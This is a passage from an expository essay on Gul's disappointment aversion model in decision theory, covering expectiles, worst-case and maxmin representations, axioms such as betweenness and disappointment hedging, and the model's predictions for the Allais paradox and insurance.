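and the expected utility of the disappointment lottery receives the remainder. With β at 1, the elation part of X gives 60 or 120 with equal chances, for an average of 90. Its probability of 2/3 shrinks to a weight of 1/2, and half of 90 is 45.

### Bets with two outcomes

A bet with only two outcomes needs no search, because the better outcome always elates and the worse one always disappoints. Suppose it gives x with probability p and the worse outcome y otherwise. The balance is

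p(u(x) − v) = (1 + β)(1 − p)(v − u(y))

Collecting the terms in v gives

v = [p·u(x) + (1 + β)(1 − p)·u(y)] / [1 + β(1 − p)]

The worse outcome therefore has a weight of (1 + β)(1 − p)/(1 + β(1 − p)) instead of its probability, 1 − p. This weight rises with β, from near 0 when β is near −1 to near 1 when β is very large.

| Probability of the worse outcome | β = −1/2 | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
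| 10% | 5.3% | 10% | 18.2% | 40% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 90% | 94.7% | 98.2% |

Gul's model multiplies the odds of the worse outcome by 1 + β, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At β = 1, odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, so a 10% chance is weighted as if it were 18.2%.

Bell's gambler with a certainty equivalent of $950 has a β of about 0.105 in Gul's model, close to her k of 0.1 in Bell's formula. The numbers are close because, when β is small, the value of a chance p of utility 1 in Gul's model is approximately p − βp(1 − p), which is Bell's formula with β in place of k.

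The two models give different results when the asymmetry is larger. With k at 1.5, Bell's formula gave a free 10% chance of utility 1 a value of −0.035. Gul's model gives it a value of 0.1/(1 + 0.9β), which is never negative. For someone with a β of 9, who weights shortfalls ten times as heavily as excesses, the chance is still worth about 0.011.

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt point out that for two-outcome bets, Gul's model is a special case of rank-dependent utility. The curve that converts the better outcome's probability, p, into its weight bends only one way. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the weight is less than p if β is positive and greater than p if β is negative. The model therefore cannot describe someone who overweights a small chance of winning and underweights a large one.

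With three outcomes, Gul's model no longer resembles rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability and rank but not on how good it is. In Gul's model, the weights for X at β = 1 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the middle outcome is lowered from 60 to 30, it keeps its rank and its probability of 1/3, but it now disappoints. The weights become 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the value is 36. The weights change at 40, where the middle outcome equals the value of the act.

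### The value as an estimate

Gul's equation gives a number for any act, but it is awkward to reason with because the adjusted utility changes from one act to the next. Economists have since found several formulas that define the same v directly. They all give 45 for X when β is 1, but some things are easier to see or compute with one formula than with another.

One of them came from statistics before Gul's model existed. *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (Powell and Newey, 1987) is about regression, the fitting of lines to data. Ordinary regression penalises an error by its square, and the number with the smallest average squared error is the mean. Powell and Newey studied what happens when errors on one side are penalised more heavily than errors on the other. The resulting numbers, now called *expectiles*, relate to the mean roughly as quantiles relate to the median, and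 they found them much simpler to calculate than quantile regression estimates.

For an act, the penalty on a trial value v is

- (u(x) − v)² when the outcome is at or above v;
- (1 + β)(u(x) − v)² when it is below.

The value of the act is the v with the lowest average penalty. For X with β at 1, a trial value of 45 has an average penalty of (2 × 45² + 15² + 75²)/3 = 3,300, while trial values of 30 and 60 both have an average penalty of 3,600. This agrees with Gul's model because the slope of the average penalty is zero at its lowest point, and setting the slope to zero gives the balance between elation and disappointment. Statisticians label expectiles by the share of the weight that excesses receive, which here is 1/(2 + β). So 45 is the 1/3-expectile of X, 60 the 1/2-expectile, and 75 the 2/3-expectile.

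Bellini and colleagues (2024) knew of nobody who had previously noticed this connection between expectiles and disappointment aversion. It allows results from the large literature on expectiles to be applied to Gul's model. For example, adding 10 to every utility adds 10 to the value, and doubling every utility doubles it, so the choice of scale for u doesn't affect the person's rankings. Expectiles also depend on how far outcomes lie from them, while quantiles depend only on how much probability lies on each side. If the best outcome of X rises from 120 to 1,200, its median stays at 60, but its value at β = 1 rises from 45 to 264.

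Financial analysts use the same balance to measure portfolio performance. According to *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025), Bellini and Di Bernardino explained expectiles in terms of this popular measure, called the gain-loss ratio. Against a benchmark of 45, X has an average gain of 30 and an average loss of 15, so its ratio is 2. A person values an act at the benchmark where its gain-loss ratio equals 1 + β.

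Bellini and colleagues (2026) interpret the penalty psychologically. On their account, the person looks for the sure level of utility that best approximates the act, knowing that shortfalls will feel larger than excesses. This is a reasonable picture of how someone might arrive at an act's value. The penalty only determines that value, and she then chooses the act with the highest value, not the one with the lowest penalty. For example, she prefers X to a sure 0, even though X has a penalty of 3,300 and a sure 0 has a penalty of zero.

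### The value as a worst case

In *maxmin expected utility*, a theory that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, a person considers a set of probability distributions and values each act by its lowest expected utility across the set, as if a hostile opponent chose the distribution. Bellini and colleagues (2026) prove that a disappointment averse person in Gul's model behaves this way, with a particular set. Each distribution in the set comes from taking the ordinary probabilities, choosing an event, and multiplying its odds by 1 + β. The relative probabilities of states inside the event do not change, nor do those of states outside it.

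For X with β = 1, this means doubling the odds of one or more states. There are only seven ways to do this, including one that changes nothing.

| Outcomes with doubled odds | Probabilities of 0, 60 and 120 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 60 |
| 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | **45** |
| 60 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 60 |
| 120 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | **75** |
| 0 and 60 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 48 |
| 0 and 120 | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 60 |
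| 60 and 120 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 72 |

The lowest figure is 45, and it comes from doubling the odds of the only state that disappoints. (The trial values of 48 and 72 from the search above are here as well. Each wrong sorting of the outcomes is a row of this table.)

The disappointment states always make the worst event because no other choice of event gives a lower weighted average of utilities. When exactly these states get extra weight, the weighted gaps between each state's utility and the true value v sum to zero. Giving extra weight to an elation state as well would increase a positive weighted gap, and removing it from a disappointment state would shrink a negative one. Either change would raise the weighted average above v.

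When β is negative, 1 + β is below 1, so disappointment states lose weight instead of gaining it. Reducing the weight on an elation state, or restoring the full weight of a disappointment state, lowers the average, so the value of the act is the highest expected utility in the set. The table already covers β = −1/2, because halving the odds of an event is the same as doubling the odds of its complement. An elation seeker with this β considers the same seven distributions as the person with a β of 1 but takes the best one, which gives the act a value of 75.

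Bellini and colleagues also show that a much larger set gives the same value, namely the set of all distributions that change the relative odds of any two states by a factor of at most 1 + β. Statisticians have used sets like this since the early 1990s to check how much a conclusion depends on the exact probabilities they assumed. A disappointment averse value can therefore also serve as a cautious estimate for someone who trusts her probabilities only up to a factor of 1 + β. The larger β is, the more errors she guards against, and as β grows without limit, the value of an act falls to the utility of its worst outcome.

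### The value as the most cautious of many certainty equivalents

Another way to describe Gul's model is to distort the utilities instead of the probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva start from the adjusted utility in Gul's equation but replace the unknown v with a fixed level z. Each z gives an ordinary utility function k_z, with no circularity, and a lottery has a certainty equivalent under each k_z, calculated by expected utility. They prove that the lottery's certainty equivalent in Gul's model is the lowest of these across all z when β is positive and the highest when β is negative.

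Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility, so that X pays $0, $60 or $120. When β is 1, k_z(x) equals x if x is at most z, and the midpoint between x and z if x is greater than z.

| Level z | Average of k_z over X | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $60 |
| 30 | 40 | $50 |
| 45 | 45 | $45 |
| 60 | 50 | $50 |
| 90 | 55 | $55 |
| 120 | 60 | $60 |

The minimum is at z = 45, where the fixed level equals the value of the act. When β = −1/2, the function rises twice as steeply above z as below it. The certainty equivalent is then $70 at z = 60 and z = 90, and $75 at z = 75, and the person takes the maximum.

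This form is the most useful for predicting choices. Gul's value has kinks, where the usual calculus methods for finding the best option fail. But when β is positive, each k_z is u with its slope reduced above z, so it describes someone more risk averse than an expected utility maximiser with utility u. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use this to show a result about sets of options that include their own limits and all random mixtures of their options. Whatever a disappointment averse person chooses from such a set would also be the best choice for some expected utility maximiser who is more risk averse than u implies. They have a similar result for acts.

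Results that economists had proved about risk aversion then extend to disappointment aversion with little extra work. A disappointment averse investor invests no more in a risky asset than an expected utility maximiser with the same u does. In a model where the seller of a project decides in advance how much to disclose about its quality, a disappointment averse seller discloses less, because more disclosure makes the buyer's response more variable.

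An action is justifiable if it is the best choice under some belief about what will happen. An expected utility maximiser can justify every action that an elation seeker with the same u can justify, and possibly others. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues get no such result for disappointment aversion, because their method compares each person with expected utility maximisers who are more risk averse, and those maximisers can justify more actions.

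Disappointment aversion still differs from expected utility. An expected utility maximiser may need a different utility function for each set of options to match the person's choices, so no single function will predict them all.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the explicit form may also be closer to how people think, since it is easier to imagine someone being cautious than solving an implicit equation. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the usual "as if" standard, which only requires a theory to get the choices right. The argument isn't strong, because comparing certainty equivalents across infinitely many utility functions is no easier than guessing a value and correcting it, which took two steps for X.

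### Is the worst case a form of pessimism?

The weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for X look like a pessimist's beliefs, and Gul and Pesendorfer (2023), in *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, call β a pessimism parameter. If the label is literal, a disappointment averse person is wrong about the odds, and better information should correct her mistake. Otherwise, she may know the odds perfectly well.

The weights in Gul's model are hard to interpret as beliefs. Suppose bet H pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and bet T pays $100 if it lands tails. Someone with a β of 1 who values every dollar equally gives the losing side a weight of 2/3, so each bet is worth about $33 to her. She therefore weights tails at 2/3 when she considers H, and heads at 2/3 when she considers T. If she really believed that tails had a 2/3 chance, she would pay about $67 for T. To treat the weights as beliefs, we would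 have to suppose she thinks the coin is more likely to land against whichever bet she holds. Bellini and colleagues (2026) do describe the opponent as a "malevolent Nature", but they also call its scenarios fictitious.

A belief that favoured one side of the coin would affect her choices. The more general model in the 2024 paper by Bellini and colleagues lets a person use one set of probabilities for elation and another for disappointment. Suppose shortfalls count double, and she gives heads a probability of 0.5 when working out elation but 0.6 when working out disappointment. Bet H is then worth about $38 and bet T about $29. In Gul's model, two bets with the same chances of the same outcomes always have the same value, so this difference can't arise.

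Ordinary expected utility preferences can also be made to look pessimistic. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2017) proves that these preferences have endless alternative descriptions in which the probabilities depend on an act's possible outcomes. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of dollars. She values a 50–50 chance of $100 or nothing at $25. We could equally say that she values every dollar the same but treats her chance of winning as only 1/4. If the losing prize were $36 instead of nothing, she would value the bet at $64, and we would have to change that chance to 7/16. If every risk averse expected utility maximiser can be described as a pessimist in this way, then the existence of a worst-case formula is poor evidence that someone is pessimistic. Such descriptions may still sometimes capture real optimism or pessimism,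 as Dillenberger and colleagues suggest.

Doubt about the probabilities is similar to pessimism but more sensible. Someone who thinks the chance of heads could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and who wants to be safe, will value each bet at $33 without considering disappointment. She will make the same choices between these bets as a person with a β of 1. So the worst-case form also weakens the case for disappointment a little, since a wish for safety can produce the same number.

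Bets with known odds can help us tell whether someone is cautious because she doubts her judgement or because she dislikes disappointment. An earlier version of *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* similarly proposes adding lotteries with objective probabilities to tell optimists from pessimists. Suppose our cautious bettor also considers a $100 bet on an unfamiliar event that she thinks has exactly a 50% chance of happening. If she pays $50 for the bet on a well-tested coin but $33 for the bet on the unfamiliar event, she doubts her judgement about the event. Disappointment can't explain the difference, because losing either bet would be equally disappointing. If she pays $33 for both, doubt is a poor explanation, because the coin's odds are known. She could still be mistaken about the coin, but we can ask her. If she says it is fair and still pays only $33, she is giving the losing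 side extra weight without believing that it is more likely.

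## Axioms that distinguish the two attitudes

Gul's equation describes how a person values acts, whereas axioms are conditions on her choices, which are all an observer sees. Gul derived the model from a weakened independence axiom. That axiom holds for every β above −1, so it can't distinguish disappointment aversion from elation seeking. Later axioms distinguish the two by referring to the states in which acts disappoint.

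### Independence between lotteries that split alike

Gul requires independence only between lotteries that divide into elation and disappointment parts in the same way. In the model, this means that the lotteries have the same probability of disappointment and that mixing them with another lottery doesn't move any outcome from one part to the other.

Suppose there are three equally likely states, in which act W gives utility 20, 60 and 100 and act X gives 0, 60 and 120. With β at 1, W is worth 50 and X is worth 45, and only the worst outcome of each is disappointing. The table compares them with a sure utility of 47, first as they stand and then with a 1/4 chance of getting 0 instead.

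| | As it stands | With a 1/4 chance of 0 instead |
|---|---|---|
| W | 50 | 33.3 |
| Sure 47 | 47 | 28.2 |
| X | 45 | 30 |

W is still preferred to X, as Gul's axiom requires. The value of each is a weighted sum of utilities divided by the total weight, and the total weight is the same for both because both have the same chance of a disappointing outcome. The extra chance of 0 changes both sums in the same way, so it can't reverse their order.

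The preference for the sure 47 over X reverses, which full independence forbids. Gul's axiom doesn't apply to this pair because the two don't share a split. The sure 47 has no chance of disappointing, while X has a 1/3 chance. Such reversals are known as the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais. Bellini and colleagues (2024) describe Gul's aim as finding the smallest extension of expected utility that allows them.

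### Betweenness

Gul's preferences also satisfy *betweenness*, the axiom that a random mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as each of them. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries should not mind if a coin toss decides which one she gets.

With β at 1, for example, X is as good as a sure 45. Suppose a coin toss decides between them. Measured from 45, X has an expected elation of 30 and an expected disappointment of 15, while the sure 45 has neither. The mixture therefore has an expected elation of 15 and an expected disappointment of 7.5. The expected elation is still twice the expected disappointment, so the mixture is also worth 45.

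Bellini and colleagues (2026) give the general proof for acts, and it works the same way. If two lotteries have the same value v, then in each one expected elation above v is 1 + β times expected disappointment below v. Mixing the lotteries averages their expected elations and averages their expected disappointments, so the same ratio holds and the mixture also has value v.

Theories that compare each outcome with every other outcome generally fail this test. A person who follows Kőszegi and Rabin's choice-acclimating formula with k = 1/2 values X at about 46.7. She values a coin toss between X and a sure 46.7 at only about 44.4, so she would pay to avoid the toss.

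Betweenness can be shown in a triangle where each point is a lottery over three fixed outcomes. Under expected utility, equally good lotteries lie on parallel straight lines. As *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains, under betweenness the lines are still straight but can have different slopes.

Eddie Dekel proved in 1986 that a person whose preferences satisfy betweenness behaves as if she had a separate utility function for each level of value. A lottery's value is the level that equals its expected utility under that level's function. Gul's adjusted utility k_v is one of many such families, so betweenness alone doesn't lead to his model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues construct another family, for outcomes between 0 and 1, in which each excess over the reference point is multiplied by the outcome itself. This reduces elation less for larger prizes.

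### Why these axioms leave the sign of β open

The arguments for both axioms hold for any β above −1. The argument for weak independence requires the two lotteries to have the same total weight, and the one for betweenness requires them to balance at the same ratio. Someone who weights shortfalls twice as heavily as excesses (a ratio of 2) therefore satisfies both axioms, as does someone who weights them half as heavily (a ratio of 1/2).

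Gul's axioms do not determine the sign of β. Bellini and colleagues (2026) see this as a weakness of the original theory, because its interpretation then depends more on the formula than on the axioms. We need other observations to find the sign. Gul identifies Allais-type behaviour with positive values of β.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use a more precise condition, *negative certainty independence*. If a person finds a lottery at least as good as a sure amount, then after both are mixed with the same third lottery, the person must still find the first lottery's mixture at least as good as the sure amount's. Mixing may therefore switch a person's choice from the sure option to the risky one, as in the table above, but not the reverse. Disappointment averse preferences in Gul's model satisfy this condition.

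Elation seekers satisfy the opposite condition and make the opposite switch. With β at −1/2, X is worth 75 to them, so they prefer it to a sure 74. When a 1/4 chance of 0 is added to both options, they prefer the mixture with 74, which is worth about 63.4, to the mixture with X, which is worth 60.

This condition can be used to test the sign of β for someone who already fits Gul's model. But it concerns certainty rather than disappointment, and a person could prefer sure things for other reasons. It also doesn't imply Gul's model when combined with betweenness, because the other family that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues construct satisfies both conditions.

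### Mixing acts that disappoint together

Bellini and colleagues (2026) state their axiom in terms of disappointment. They use a different kind of mixture, in which the person holds half of each act instead of tossing a coin to choose between them. In every state, the utility of an equal mixture's outcome is halfway between the utilities of the two acts' outcomes. Such mixtures depend on which outcomes of the two acts occur in the same state.

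The table mixes W with X and then with X reversed, which gives 120, 60 and 0. The last three columns show what each act is worth to people with different values of β.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| X | 0 | 60 | 120 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| X reversed | 120 | 60 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Half W, half X | 10 | 60 | 110 | 47.5 | 60 | 72.5 |
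| Half W, half X reversed | 70 | 60 | 50 | 57.5 | 60 | 62.5 |

X and its reversal are the same lottery, so everyone is indifferent between them. But the disappointment averse person with a β of 1 values the mixture of W with X reversed 10 points more than the mixture of W with X. W and X both disappoint in state 1, so neither offsets the other's low payoff there. X reversed gives 120 in state 1, which offsets W's 20, and W gives 100 in state 3, which offsets the 0 from X reversed.

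The axiom of *disappointment hedging* generalises this preference. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and W disappoints in exactly the same states as X. Then half W and half Y must be at least as good as half W and half X. *Elation speculating* requires the opposite, that half W and half X be at least as good as half W and half Y. The person with a β of −1/2 satisfies elation speculating. W and X both elate her only in state 3, and she prefers to concentrate her gains there.

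When β is 1, W, X and their mixture all put a weight of 1/2 on state 1 and 1/4 on each of the other states. The mixture's value of 47.5 is therefore exactly halfway between the values of the two acts, 50 and 45. In Gul's model, this is true of any two acts that disappoint in the same states.

In its worst-case form, the model values an act by its lowest expected utility across a set of distributions, so no act Y that is equally as good as X can do worse than X when mixed with W. The same distribution is worst for both W and X, so their mixture gets no more than the average of their lowest expected utilities. The worst distributions for W and Y may differ, but whichever distribution is worst for their mixture gives each act at least its own lowest expected utility, so the mixture gets at least the same average.

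In the special case where W is X itself, the axiom requires half X and half Y to be at least as good as X whenever X and Y are equally good. This is the *ambiguity hedging* axiom, which theorists of maxmin expected utility had already used. For example, each of the earlier bets on heads and tails was worth about $33 with β at 1, but half of each pays a certain $50.

### What else the theorem assumes

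Bellini and colleagues (2026) prove that disappointment hedging and two other conditions hold together exactly when a person follows Gul's model with β at or above zero. If elation speculating replaces disappointment hedging, β is between −1 and zero. A person who satisfies both axioms has a β of exactly zero and maximises expected utility. A person's choices determine β uniquely and the utility function up to scale and zero point.

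Another condition, *probabilistic sophistication*, requires an act to be at least as good as another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome. As a result, only the probabilities of outcomes matter when the person considers one act at a time. A gambler who would pay extra to bet on red rather than on another color with the same odds violates this condition.

The remaining condition, *invariant biseparability*, keeps a person's taste for outcomes separate from her attitude to uncertainty. She must have a utility function such that shifting or rescaling all of an act's utilities shifts or rescales its value by the same amount, as it does for expectiles. This rules out someone who weights shortfalls more heavily only when a lot is at stake. It also makes the halfway outcomes meaningful, because an observer can work out from her bets which outcome's utility is halfway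 between those of two others.

The theorem also has two technical requirements, that the outcomes form a continuum and that the states be either infinitely divisible or finite in number and equally likely. In a separate result, Bellini and colleagues assume that halfway outcomes are known and show that a much weaker condition can then replace invariant biseparability. They conclude that the result depends mainly on the assumptions about hedging and probabilistic sophistication.

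Rank-dependent utility satisfies both of the other conditions, so only disappointment hedging separates it from Gul's model. Suppose act B gives 20, 100 and 60, and X′ gives 0, 120 and 60, which is X with its two better outcomes swapped. With β at 1, all three acts disappoint only in state 1. The hedging axiom then applies in both directions, so mixing B with X must be as good as mixing it with X′. The first mixture gives 10, 80 and 90, and the second gives 10, 110 and 60. Both are worth 47.5 in Gul's model. A rank-dependent person who gives the worst, middle and best outcomes weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 values them at about 51.1 and 48.9. She prefers the first mixture because she likes to even out her good outcomes as well as avoid bad ones, and the axiom rules out that preference.

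### Two sets of probabilities

What happens without probabilistic sophistication? Bellini and colleagues (2024) keep a version of the hedging axiom that adds acts together instead of averaging them. They assume in addition only that the person always prefers more to less and that her preferences have no sudden jumps. They prove that, with four or more states, she then values an act by a *duet expectile*. This is the number y that solves

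E_P[(X − y)⁺] = (1 + β) E_Q[(y − X)⁺]

where the probability measure P applies to elation states and Q to disappointment states. (The result fails with three states, and infinitely many states require a further continuity condition.) The person's choices determine β and both measures uniquely.

The axiom also requires that

P(s) ≤ (1 + β) Q(s)

for every state s. A state must therefore count for at least as much when the act disappoints there as when it elates. It isn't enough for β to be positive. Suppose β is 1 and P gives heads and tails 1/2 each, but Q gives tails only 0.2. Tails then counts for 0.5 when it elates and only 0.4 when it disappoints. A bet of $100 on heads, which disappoints on tails, is worth about $56 to this person, more than its average of $50 under P. Bellini and colleagues show that the condition holds exactly when a person never values an act above its average under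 P. The same is true of Q.

Two measures can produce odd rankings. Suppose exactly one of three events A, B and C will occur, and β is again 1.

| Event | P (elation) | Q (disappointment) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A $100 bet on A is worth about $22 and one on B is worth $20, so she prefers the bet on A. But if C also wins, she prefers the bet on B or C, worth $50, to the one on A or C, worth about $47. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of subjective probability in the 1930s, ruled out such reversals with an axiom now called *event independence*, which says that if a bet on A is at least as good as one on B, adding the same separate event to both must not reverse the order. Bellini and colleagues prove that when the states are infinitely divisible, adding event independence forces P and Q to coincide. Adding probabilistic sophistication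 does the same. Both cases leave only Gul's balance with each dollar worth the same. To allow for other utility functions, they extend the result to acts whose outcomes are lotteries.

P and Q can't both represent the person's beliefs about the world, but they may still describe someone who dwells on B when she imagines losing and on A when she imagines winning. Neither she nor I can assume both her measures are well calibrated, so the model seems more useful for describing choices than for guiding them.

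### Gul and Pesendorfer's route through betweenness

Gul and Pesendorfer reach the model from lotteries alone. Their 2023 paper studies *Lorenz expected utility*, in which a lottery's value is its expected utility multiplied by a discount for how unequally the utility is spread over its outcomes. They measure the spread with a Lorenz curve, a tool that economists use to study income inequality. Here L(ω) is the share of total utility that comes from the worst fraction ω of outcomes. For a disappointment averse person in Gul's model, the discount is the lowest value, across all ω, of

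(1 + βL(ω)) / (1 + βω)

The worst third of X contributes nothing to the total, and the worst two thirds contribute a third of it. When β is 1, the corresponding ratios are 0.75 and 0.8. The discount is the smaller ratio, 0.75, and multiplying it by the average of 60 gives 45, as before.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that adding betweenness to Lorenz expected utility leads to a family of models larger than Gul's, which they credit to Klaus Nehring. In this family, each gap from the reference point may be raised to a power before the two sides are balanced. If a person squares the gaps and gives both sides equal weight, she values a 10% chance of utility 100 at 25 and a 90% chance at 75, so she overvalues long shots and undervalues near-certainties.

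Squaring the gaps also makes her dislike hedging. Half of a bet on one 10% event plus half of the same bet on a separate 10% event gives her a 20% chance of 50, which is worth only about 16.7 to her, although each full bet is worth 25. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore add a hedging axiom, which applies only to acts whose outcomes rise and fall together. They prove that, within Lorenz expected utility, this axiom and betweenness characterise disappointment aversion. Bellini and colleagues (2026) find that in their setting, too, betweenness, probabilistic sophistication and invariant biseparability still allow the gaps to be raised to a power, and that ambiguity hedging rules this out.

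Gul and Pesendorfer's 2026 version uses first-order risk aversion and betweenness instead, according to Bellini and colleagues. *First-order risk aversion* is a dislike of small risks that shrinks in proportion to the size of the risk, not to its square. With β at 1, a coin toss between 57 and 63 is worth 59, which is 1 below its average. A toss between 59.7 and 60.3 is worth 0.1 below its average, so a tenth of the risk brings a tenth of the discount. Expected utility has no such discount when we measure risk in units of utility. In *Rank Dependent Disappointment Aversion*, Pesendorfer presents the discount as a measure of this attitude and describes a wider class of preferences that contains both Gul's model and rank-dependent utility.

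Bellini and colleagues prove that, given probabilistic sophistication and invariant biseparability, disappointment hedging is equivalent to ambiguity hedging plus betweenness. They also show that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is a version of the worst-case form for lotteries in which only the worst outcomes, up to some cut-off, can receive extra weight.

Betweenness is easier to test because an experimenter needs only lotteries with known odds, but Bellini and colleagues acknowledge that its connection with disappointment is unclear. Disappointment hedging has an explicit connection with disappointment, but testing it requires finding out in which states each act disappoints. An experimenter could do this by asking whether the person would rather keep the act or accept the outcome it gives in a particular state.

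### Whether a rational person should accept disappointment hedging

The axiom permits indifference, so an expected utility maximiser always satisfies it. Such a person values both mixtures in the earlier table at 60. The question is whether it is reasonable to value one at 57.5 and the other at 47.5.

Bellini and colleagues (2024) defend hedging as a principle of diversification. Investments that lose money at the same time make a bad situation worse, and they compare such a portfolio to excessive borrowing in financial markets. This is good advice about money, in large part because of diminishing marginal utility. A dollar is worth more to an investor who has just lost most of her savings. The numbers in the table are utilities, so they already include this effect. Since the two mixtures have the same average utility, a strict preference between them needs another justification.

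If the utilities leave out disappointment, a person who expects to feel it when an act falls short has a reason to want acts that offset each other. But someone with a positive β will violate the Sure Thing Principle in some choices. Our disappointment averse person preferred a sure 47 to X, then preferred X once both options had a 1/4 chance of giving 0. This is a mistake if rationality requires following the Sure Thing Principle. I think the principle is less compelling for someone whose feelings about an outcome depend on what else could have happened, because the added chance of 0 changes how disappointing the other outcomes are. Strict hedging then seems permissible, though a person without such feelings has no obligation to adopt it.

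The same defence applies to elation seeking. A person who enjoys exceeding her expectations more than she minds falling short has a reason to concentrate her gains. She violates the Sure Thing Principle in the same way, so it would be hard to call only one of the two attitudes rational on these grounds.

A generally cautious person may still reject the axiom, because it requires her to be indifferent between the outcomes 10, 80 and 90 and the outcomes 10, 110 and 60. That indifference makes sense if she cares only about the size of her elation and disappointment, and if each grows in proportion to the gap. If one large disappointment affects her more than two half its size, or if she likes even outcomes, she has a reason to prefer one set to the other.

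The case for hedging also depends on her judging the mixture as a whole, as the axiom assumes. Suppose she instead follows each investment separately. If she holds half of W and half of X, both disappoint her in state 1. If she replaces X with its reversal, W still disappoints her in state 1, and the reversal disappoints her in state 3. The hedge spreads her disappointment over two states instead of one, but doesn't reduce its expected amount.

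## What the asymmetry predicts for a single risky choice

Gul weakened the independence axiom to make room for the Allais paradox, and we can check the simplest version of the paradox with the formula for two-outcome bets. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, a chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is worth

px / (1 + β(1 − p))

Most of the people Kahneman and Tversky asked preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Economists call this the *common ratio effect*, because dividing both chances by the same number changes the choice.

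The 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 3,200/(1 + 0.2β), which is less than $3,000 when β is above 1/3. The 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 800/(1 + 0.8β), and the 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 750/(1 + 0.75β). Cross-multiplying gives 800 + 600β for the 20% chance and 750 + 600β for the 25% chance, so the 20% chance is better at any β. Everyone with linear utility and a β above 1/3 therefore chooses as the majority did.

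| Option | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | $2,667 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | $429 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | $444 |

### Why certainty matters so much

With β at 1, someone who takes the 80% chance of $4,000 and loses ends up $2,667 below what the bet was worth to her. When both chances are cut to a quarter, losing leaves her only about $430 or $440 below what her bet was worth, whichever she takes, so disappointment no longer favours the smaller prize by enough to matter.

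When β is 1, reducing the chance of winning from 100% to 99% lowers the gamble's value by about 2% of the prize, while reducing it from 1% to zero lowers the value by about 0.5% of the prize. In general, a small change in probability affects the value (1 + β)² times as much near certainty as it does near impossibility.

These results depend on linear utility. If utility is dollars raised to the power 0.85, the sure $3,000 beats the 80% chance of $4,000 when β is only 0.11, but the 20% chance of $4,000 stops being the better long shot when β reaches about 0.64. If utility is the square root of dollars, no positive β gives the pattern, because the extra $1,000 adds too little utility.

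Allais's own example is harder for the model. People choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The paradoxical combination is to take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

With linear utility, that combination requires a β above 39. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of U, expected utility would require U to be both below and above 1.1. With β at 1, any U between about 1.11 and 1.2 works. Disappointment aversion of that strength therefore allows the combination, but only for someone who values $5 million at most 20% more than $1 million. Experimenters dispute how common the pattern is.

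### Small risks

Consider an even chance of winning or losing h. If v is the value of this bet measured from present wealth, the balance between elation and disappointment is

h − v = (1 + β)(v + h)

which gives v = −hβ/(2 + β). A disappointment averse person would therefore pay up to hβ/(2 + β) to avoid the bet. Because this premium is proportional to h, she is first-order risk averse.

An expected utility maximiser with a smooth utility function pays a premium roughly proportional to h². Suppose such a person has $10,000 and a *relative risk aversion* of 2, meaning the value of an extra dollar falls by about 2% when wealth rises by 1%. The table compares her with someone who values every dollar equally but has a β of 0.18.

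| Amount at stake (h) | Premium from curved utility | Premium from disappointment aversion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.0001 | $0.08 |
| $10 | $0.01 | $0.83 |
| $100 | $1 | $8 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $83 |

A smooth utility curve is almost straight over a small range, so an expected utility maximiser is nearly indifferent to a fair coin toss for a dollar. The value a disappointment averse person places on a bet has a kink at certainty, so she weighs a dollar lost 1 + β times as heavily as a dollar gained, however small the bet.

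One consequence is a taste for full insurance. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a loss, and each dollar of cover costs π. Someone with full cover who gives up the last dollar of it saves π if nothing happens and is 1 − π worse off if the loss occurs. With β at 1, she keeps that last dollar of cover as long as

0.99π ≤ 2 × 0.01(1 − π)

so she insures fully at any price up to about 1.98 cents per dollar, almost double the fair price of one cent. An expected utility maximiser with smooth utility always leaves some of the loss uninsured if the price is even slightly above one cent.

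People may differ in which kind of risk aversion they show. Ang, Bekaert and Liu (2005), in *Why stocks may disappoint*, cite a 1994 experiment by Graham Loomes and Uzi Segal in which some behaviour fitted first-order risk aversion and some fitted the smooth kind. Loomes and Segal also noted that the first-order aversion in Gul's model might be too weak to explain their results.

### Rabin's calibration problem

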